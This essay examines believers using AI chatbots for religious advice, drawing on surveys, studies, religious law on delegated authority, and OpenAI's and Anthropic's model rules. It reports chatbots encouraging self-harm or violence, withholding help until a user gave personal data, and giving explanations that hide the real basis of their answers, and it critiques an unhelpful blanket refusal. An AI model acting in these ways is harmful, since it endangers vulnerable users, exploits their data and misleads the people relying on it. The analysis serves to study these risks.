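A few people come to much worse harm. In Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University report that Fenton found numerous cases in which chatbots had condoned or encouraged users harming themselves or others after long, intense conversations. They also got Hindu chatbots to justify violence as a duty, as journalists had done in 2023.

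They then interviewed 28 religious leaders from the six largest faiths in Britain. Most feared that dependence on AI and the loss of face-to-face relationships could increase mental illness. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, expects that local clergy will be "picking up the pieces" without training for it.

These interviews are good evidence of what religious leaders fear, but Fenton and Shannahan did not interview users, and they acknowledge that no official statistics exist. Individual cases cannot show how common the harm is. They also leave the cause uncertain, because religious delusions were common in psychosis long before computers existed. A chatbot could still make a delusion worse by agreeing with it. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, notes that such episodes often begin with ordinary questions, so a developer cannot prevent them just by blocking strange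 questions.

A milder worry is that each believer will end up with a private religion. Some of the leaders told Open Forum that chatbots might fuse scriptures and beliefs into something new. In *Should You Talk to God Using an App?* (Barlow, 2026), Margarita Guillory, who studies religion and technology at Boston University, sees a risk for religious traditions when individuality "begins to subsume community". People mixed their own religions before chatbots, using bookshops and the internet, and nobody appears to have measured whether AI has sped this up. It plausibly would, since a user can get a Buddhist reading of the Psalms in seconds without a Buddhist or a Jew there to object.

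### When temples tried robot preachers

Before ChatGPT, some temples had robots preach to worshippers, and psychologists measured the effect. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues, describes three studies.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, the Kyoto temple with the android Mindar. It compared visitors who had heard Mindar with those who had heard a human priest. Visitors were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning people at a Taoist temple to hear a sermon from a robot or a priest. In the third, American Christians read a sermon online, and some were told that an AI had written it.

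People found the machines less credible than human preachers each time. In the temples, those who had heard a robot also showed less commitment, for instance by donating less. The researchers' explanation is that people believe a preacher who seems to have a mind and to mean what he says. New Polity's essay on Magisterium AI makes a similar theological argument.

The worshippers trusted the robot less and thought less of the temple that used it, which does not support the fear that machines will captivate believers. The risk was to the institution, so the result is more a warning for churches that want their own chatbot than for believers who use ChatGPT. The result is also old, and Mindar could only recite. Hearing a sermon in public is different from asking a question in private. Barna found that a third of practising Christians rate AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, which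 suggests that a program that can converse can now seem credible to many people.

### Privacy, access and a way to a person

*Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the experience of Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga teacher in Chennai whose niece died in a car crash in 2024. She arranged for her grieving sister to meet a famous guru, who told her that the death was the work of karma and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. Vaidyanathan called this cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT, which she said did not judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, but he has little time, and AI is always available.

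Her story illustrates the benefits that defenders claim for AI. The family could speak freely, at any hour, after a human adviser had hurt them, and the chatbot did not stop them from finding a better adviser. One family's experience is weak evidence, and a critic could say that ChatGPT comforted them by leaving out a doctrine they believe in. But the guru may have counseled them badly by raising a sound doctrine at a terrible time.

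A 17-year-old who helps lead a parish youth group wrote the essay that prompted U.S. Catholic's survey. The writer says a chatbot is never irritable or busy and never calls a question ridiculous, which matters to a teenager who lies awake wondering whether God exists. But they also fear that young people are "mistaking the doorway for the room".

There is little evidence on whether consulting AI draws people further into religious life. A quarter of the magazine's respondents agreed that using AI for spiritual questions had made them more likely to read the Bible or other spiritual books. Since 62% had never asked a chatbot such a question, that would be about two thirds of users if everyone who agreed had asked one. In Barna's research, roughly four in ten practising Christians said that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Both figures reflect people's own impressions,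 and someone who feels helped may still see less of other believers.

Consulting a chatbot is less private than it feels. People who avoid a pastor because they fear gossip may be giving a company or a church a written record. When Fenton asked "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, for the church's congregations in Coventry, it would not list them until he gave his name, email address and phone number. After he declined, it led him in a prayer for salvation and then asked for his details again.

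For most believers, who ask a chatbot now and then and also talk to people, the likely benefit seems greater than the likely harm. The benefit is less likely to outweigh the harm for someone who talks to a chatbot every night and to nobody else. Dependence is most likely when people use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one American adult in ten uses them this way. That is more than 25 million people.

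### A study that would settle more of it

A survey cannot show whether relying on AI weakens believers, because people who are already lonely or doubting may be the ones who turn to it. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) calls on social and computer scientists to study together how AI affects different groups of people. Researchers running an experiment could not keep half a congregation from using ChatGPT for a year, but they could invite a randomly chosen half to use a chatbot for questions of faith, teach them how, and leave the rest alone.

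Such a study would have to be large. If the invitation led an extra 20% of people to use the chatbot regularly, and regular use reduced their contact with other believers by half a standard deviation (a medium-sized effect), the average for the whole invited group would fall by only a tenth of a standard deviation (0.2 × 0.5). To detect that with the usual 80% probability, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each half. If regular use reduced contact by only a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need about 10,000 in each half.

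Researchers should record what people do as well as what they say. They could test Leo's fear about human bonds by tracking attendance, visits to clergy and the number of people each participant confided in that month. To test whether people stop thinking for themselves, they could give participants a hard case without the chatbot and ask them to explain their decision, or show them a wrong answer and see who notices. The study would also need enough Muslims, Jews and Hindus to report on each group separately.

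A third group could use a chatbot that challenges users and suggests a person to talk to. If that group kept its friends while users of an ordinary chatbot lost theirs, the harm would come from the chatbot's design, not from consulting a machine. Churches and fatwa offices that launch their own chatbots could gather some of this evidence with little effort by opening them to randomly chosen parishes or districts first.

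A trial of this size would probably miss the worst harms. If one user in 10,000 becomes dangerously deluded, a study of 3,200 people would probably include no such cases. To find them, researchers would need hospitals and clergy to report cases, and companies to let them read the conversations with the patients' consent.

Even with the results, believers would also have to decide what counts as harm. If a woman stopped going to church after talking to a chatbot, her pastor would count that as a loss, but she might not if she had been trying for years to leave a husband whom the pastor kept telling her to obey.

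## What religious rules on delegated authority imply for model design

A pastor who tells a wife to obey her husband is claiming a say in her decision, and most religions have rules about when an adviser may do this. These rules can help AI developers who share none of the beliefs behind them, because the rules describe when it is reasonable to let someone else settle a moral question.

Six conditions recur, although no tradition lists them all together. The adviser must be qualified, know the asker's circumstances and belong to a named school. Other people must be able to hold the adviser to account, and the asker must be able to question or replace them. The asker also keeps their own conscience.

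### What each condition would require of a model

A model can show learning by passing exams, but it cannot have the piety that Ibn al-Salah required of a mufti, and no single body could certify it for all believers. It can still separate information from ruling, though this is difficult. If a user says that she is Hanafi and that her husband calmly told her "you are divorced", a model that replies only that Hanafi jurists count those words as a divorce has in effect given her a ruling. To give only information, it would have to add which facts could change the result, such as his exact words in Urdu, and tell her that it has not decided her case.

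An adviser should know the person asking, so a model should ask questions before it answers. But a chatbot that questioned everyone about everything would soon drive people away. A sensible test is to ask only when different plausible facts about the user would lead to opposite answers. By that test, a model should ask a fasting husband his age before telling him whether he may embrace his wife, but it can tell someone which month Muslims fast in without asking anything. Even with questions, a model can only partly know the user, since it cannot check what the user tells it.

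When an adviser belongs to a school, people know where the answer comes from and can't collect the easiest opinion on every question. The Talmud calls a person who adopts the lenient rulings of both the school of Hillel and the school of Shammai wicked, and a person who adopts the strict rulings of both a fool. Many Muslim jurists also condemned hunting for concessions across the schools of law. Chatbots make this very easy, because a user can rephrase a question until she gets the answer she hoped for. A model cannot belong to a school, but it can identify the school whose view it is giving, keep to that school for the rest of the conversation, and tell the user if it switches.

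A model cannot be accountable in the way al-Sharif requires of a mufti, because it cannot bear responsibility for its answers. It should therefore never present itself as holding a religious office, as the chatbot Father Justin did. When a user needs someone to take responsibility for an answer, the model should decline to answer and refer her to a person.

The Talmud has a good precedent for declining to give a ruling. Rabbi Asi left Babylonia for the Land of Israel because he could not cope with his elderly mother's demands. When he heard that she was following him, he asked Rabbi Yohanan, the leading authority of his day, whether he might leave the Land of Israel to meet her. Rabbi Yohanan answered, "I don't know." When Rabbi Asi came back a little later, Rabbi Yohanan saw that he had made up his mind to go and wished him a safe return.

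A user can question a chatbot more freely than a rabbi, at any hour and as often as they like, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. People also find reasons after reaching a conclusion, as Joseph B. Soloveitchik did on the question of military chaplains, but he could remember doing so and admit it.

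Replacing a chatbot is also easy, since a user can just open another one. But the company can replace the model without changing the chatbot's name, which makes earlier answers harder to question. Rava told his colleagues to bring him any ruling of his that looked wrong, but a user who asks a chatbot to explain last year's answer may be asking a different model from the one that gave it. A chatbot should therefore give its sources in a form that the user can save and show to somebody else.

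A model can avoid replacing the user's conscience by giving reasons, asking what she thinks and letting her decide. How much it should leave to her depends on her tradition, so a company that sets one default for everybody will get this wrong for some believers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable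 and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passage of the spec that comes closest to a theory of moral advice, and a good confessor could accept most of it. According to the passage, a model that follows only the literal request fails people when they most need help, but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would decide as the user's decision.

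Under the revised Spec, models should also use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user goes to Mass, and she asks whether she may remarry after a divorce. It has reason to mention the Church's teaching, but the rule against guessing what she wants to hear weighs against answering as a Catholic would. It could follow both instructions by attributing the teaching to the Church and asking whether she wants advice on that basis.

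OpenAI's emphasis on the user's own choice suits some religions better than others. In the now-replaced version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) approves a reply to someone asking whether to break up with a man, which begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". The graders in *FaithfulBench* marked a model down for nearly the same sentence when a Muslim asked about missing Friday prayers. Both judgements are reasonable, because no one else has the authority to end the first user's relationship, but a mufti could rule on the Muslim's excuse. Telling users to decide for themselves is itself a position on delegated authority, and Michael Avraham and most Baptists would accept it more readily than Nazir Ayyad would.

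The 2025 version also made a secular distinction similar to the one between information and ruling. On sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and finance, a model was to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. OpenAI gave two examples of wrong answers. One simply told a user who got dizzy on standing up, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The other told a user who asked whether to buy a stock only that the model was not a financial adviser. American states license doctors and lawyers but not rabbis, so a model that followed the wording closely might not offer a referral when a question about a religious divorce also calls for one.

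Clergy would have welcomed two other passages of that version. One barred a model from any relationship that undermined a user's capacity or desire for human company, a harm very close to the one Leo XIV fears. Neither developers nor users could switch that rule off. The other dealt with a user who had not slept for two nights, felt "closer to universal truths" and wanted a flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply urged the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and did not list flights. Ibn Abbas noticed the anger of the man who asked him about murder, and this example shows that a model can detect a similar sign when it appears in the text.

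Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. But he regrets that OpenAI removed passages that told models to love humanity and be curious, which the company had treated as matters of style. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

Anthropic published the current form of that constitution in January 2026. It tells Claude to give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion, and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. If asked for one, Claude may decline while acknowledging that it has a view. Claude may also explain what a religious teaching means to believers without implying that it agrees. Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice fitted to the person's situation, and it accepts reliance that the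 person would endorse on reflection.

Muslim jurists wanted a mufti to have both sound method and good character, so they would find either document incomplete on its own. Character is harder to check. A woman in Cairo can ask her neighbours whether a mufti is honest, but to judge Claude's character she has to rely mostly on tests, many of which Anthropic runs itself.

Neither company wants to act as a moral authority. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) that it does not train models to pursue the good of humanity on their own judgement, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is sound, but OpenAI also adjudicates morality when it sets a model's default behaviour. A model that presents a divorced woman with several views on remarriage as equals has already departed from the Catholic view that one of them is binding. OpenAI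 could reply that any default would offend somebody, and that users can override this one by asking.

Models also do not always follow their written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their makers' published rules, with other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time but did worse on the rule about regulated advice. Both models are old, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models still do not fully reflect the Spec. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders point out when a company's models break them, which is a small part of what accountability gives a congregation.

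### An invented case: the abusive father

In a hypothetical case, Miriam, an observant Jew, writes to a chatbot that her father beat her and her brother for years. He is now 78 and lives alone. Her aunt says the commandment to honour parents obliges her to visit him, and Miriam asks whether that is true.

An answer that issues a ruling might read, "No, you don't have to visit him, because Jewish law does not require you to honour a wicked father who has not repented."

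The answer would relieve Miriam, and a rabbi who knew her might well reach the same result. But it presents one side of a dispute as the law. Joseph Caro wrote in the Shulchan Arukh that a child must honour even a wicked father. Moses Isserles added in his gloss that, according to some, the duty does not apply unless the father has repented. The chatbot followed the gloss without finding out whether Miriam's community does, and assumed that her father had never repented. No one would take responsibility for the answer if her father died a month later and she began to doubt it. Her aunt might also describe a lonely old man and a stubborn niece to the same chatbot and receive the opposite ruling.

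A chatbot that refuses might write: "I can't advise on religious or family matters. Please speak to your rabbi."

This refusal avoids a false ruling and is the easiest answer for a company to defend, but Miriam learns nothing from it, not even that the authorities disagree. Her rabbi may be her father's oldest friend. She may also conclude from the refusal that she shouldn't have mentioned the beatings, and not mention them again.

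An answer that informs, asks and refers would be longer:

"I'm sorry he did that to you. Jewish authorities disagree about whether a child must honour a wicked father. Joseph Caro held that the child must. Moses Isserles recorded the view that the duty doesn't apply unless the father has repented, and Ashkenazi Jews usually follow Isserles. Honouring a parent mostly means seeing that he has food, clothes and help getting about, and someone else may be able to provide these. I can't rule on your case, but a rabbi would want to know more. Which community do you belong to? Has your father ever admitted what he did? Leaving your aunt aside, what do you think you owe him? Would you be safe with him? If you might not be, it would be safer not to go while you are working this out. If you ask a rabbi, it would help to find one who has dealt with abuse and isn't close to your father. I can help you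 write the question, and an abuse helpline can help you think about safety."

Miriam now knows that her aunt's claim is disputed and what the dispute depends on. She also knows how to get a ruling and has a reason not to take the question to the wrong rabbi. But the reply is long to read when she is upset, and answering its questions would mean telling a company more about her family. Some people in her position want permission, and with this reply they would have to wait for it.

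The reply is not neutral, either. It ends its account of the dispute with Isserles and the custom of Ashkenazi Jews, which makes his view sound stronger, and a different order might have left her feeling more obliged. The sentence about not going is practical advice rather than information, but a model should still give it, because Jewish law lets a danger to life override almost every commandment and the harm of a delayed visit is usually small.

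The same question from a Catholic would need a different reply. The Catechism teaches that obedience to parents ends when children leave home, but that respect does not, and that grown children should give what material and moral support they can in old age, illness or loneliness. It sets no rule about visits, so the woman has to judge what she can give, and a model would focus more on helping her think than on finding her a ruling. For a Muslim, it could cite the verse of the Quran that tells children not to obey parents who press them to worship other gods, but still to treat them kindly in this life. A mufti could then say whether a phone call is enough.

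### Moral deference

Philosophers use the term moral deference for accepting a moral claim on someone else's word. Most people readily accept a chemist's word about chemistry. Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2009 that it seems much stranger for someone who knows all the facts about animals and farms to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so.

Alison Hills offered an explanation the same year. She thought a person might gain knowledge in this way but not moral understanding, which includes being able to give the reasons and to judge a similar case alone. If Miriam accepts "no, you don't have to visit" on a chatbot's word, she has an answer about visits but is no better prepared to decide what to do when her father falls ill and asks for money.

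David Enoch defended deference in 2014 by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. He imagined a man who repeatedly supports his country's wars and later regrets it, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. If the man relies on his own judgement about the next war, he puts other people at risk for the sake of his independence. Miriam's case could be similar. People whose parents beat them often blame themselves, so her guilt may be a worse guide than an outsider's view.

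Enoch's argument requires evidence that the adviser is more reliable, and the man in his example has a record of past wars to judge by. Miriam has no such record for a chatbot. Developers could create that record only by deciding which moral answers were right.

Deferring to a mufti or a rabbi is less puzzling than deferring about whether eating meat is wrong, because what they are asked is partly factual. Miriam wants to know what halakha requires, and a rabbi has studied it for decades. Whether she should live by halakha is a separate question, which she has already answered for herself. A user with no religion who asks a chatbot whether something is wrong is much closer to McGrath's case, so the chatbot has more reason to give that user arguments rather than a verdict.

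Some philosophers have designed AI advisers around this problem. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would apply the user's own principles more consistently than the user could. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected two years later that this leaves the user too passive. They preferred a Socratic assistant that questions people about their reasons and points out gaps in them. The reply that asks Miriam what she thinks she owes her father draws on both proposals.

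Experiments suggest that a reminder to think for oneself won't be enough. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Each first read advice from ChatGPT, which argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. People's judgements shifted towards the advice even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. The dilemma was hypothetical and participants had nothing at stake, whereas Miriam has thought about her father for most of her life, so she may be harder to sway. The result is still a reason for chatbots to ask for the user's view before offering one, because a person who has already written down what she thinks can at least notice when she changes her mind.

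Popularity is poor evidence that a model is qualified. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. The comparison was fair to both because Appiah also answers strangers from a single letter. But readers' preference for an answer doesn't show that it is right, which is why other scholars judge candidates for rabbi or mufti.

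### Where the comparison with clergy fails

Most of the people who wrote the conditions for religious advisers were advisers themselves, with an interest in keeping their authority. Religious bodies have abused that authority, as Leo XIV admits in paragraph 89 of *Magnifica humanitas*. A developer who copied the rules wholesale would also copy whatever in them serves that interest.

One way to sort these rules is by whom they burden. The duty to question the asker takes up the mufti's time, and Rava's promise to withdraw a bad ruling hurt his pride. Rules like these protect the believer and are good models for AI. By contrast, Nissim of Girona explained the ban on a second opinion partly as a way to protect the first rabbi's honour. Chatbots don't need that protection, so their makers should never discourage users from asking someone else.

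Believers also choose a religious adviser for that role. A Jew who moves to a new town may look for a rabbi she respects, whereas most people started using a chatbot for recipes, work or homework and asked it about God later, without anyone in their religion recommending it for that purpose. A careless default in a popular model can mislead millions of people in the same direction, far more than the one congregation a careless rabbi misleads, and the model's users may have no other adviser to contradict it.

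Many users belong to no religious tradition. If a man with no religion asked Miriam's question, the model would have no school to name, and nobody would have the authority to rule. The model could still describe views that thoughtful people hold. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children do not owe their parents repayment for their upbringing, and that their duties come from the friendship between them. On that view, a father who destroyed the friendship has little claim to a visit. Others think that parents have a claim simply because they are parents, or that a lonely old man deserves help from whoever is in a position to give it. The model should attribute each view to the people who hold it, as it would with Caro and Isserles, because users can mistake a secular answer that names no source for common sense.

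Referral doesn't help users who have no one to turn to, so a model that only repeats "speak to someone you trust" serves them worst. It should give these users more substance than usual, including the main opinions, the reasons behind them and the relevant facts, while making clear that it is not giving a ruling.

A chatbot can also widen the search, since many muftis and rabbis answer strangers by app or email without needing their real names. If Miriam lived in a town where the only rabbi was her father's friend, a chatbot could help her write to one in another city. It could make sure her letter covered what her father did, whether he has admitted it, who looks after him now and what she is afraid of, so the rabbi would not have to guess.
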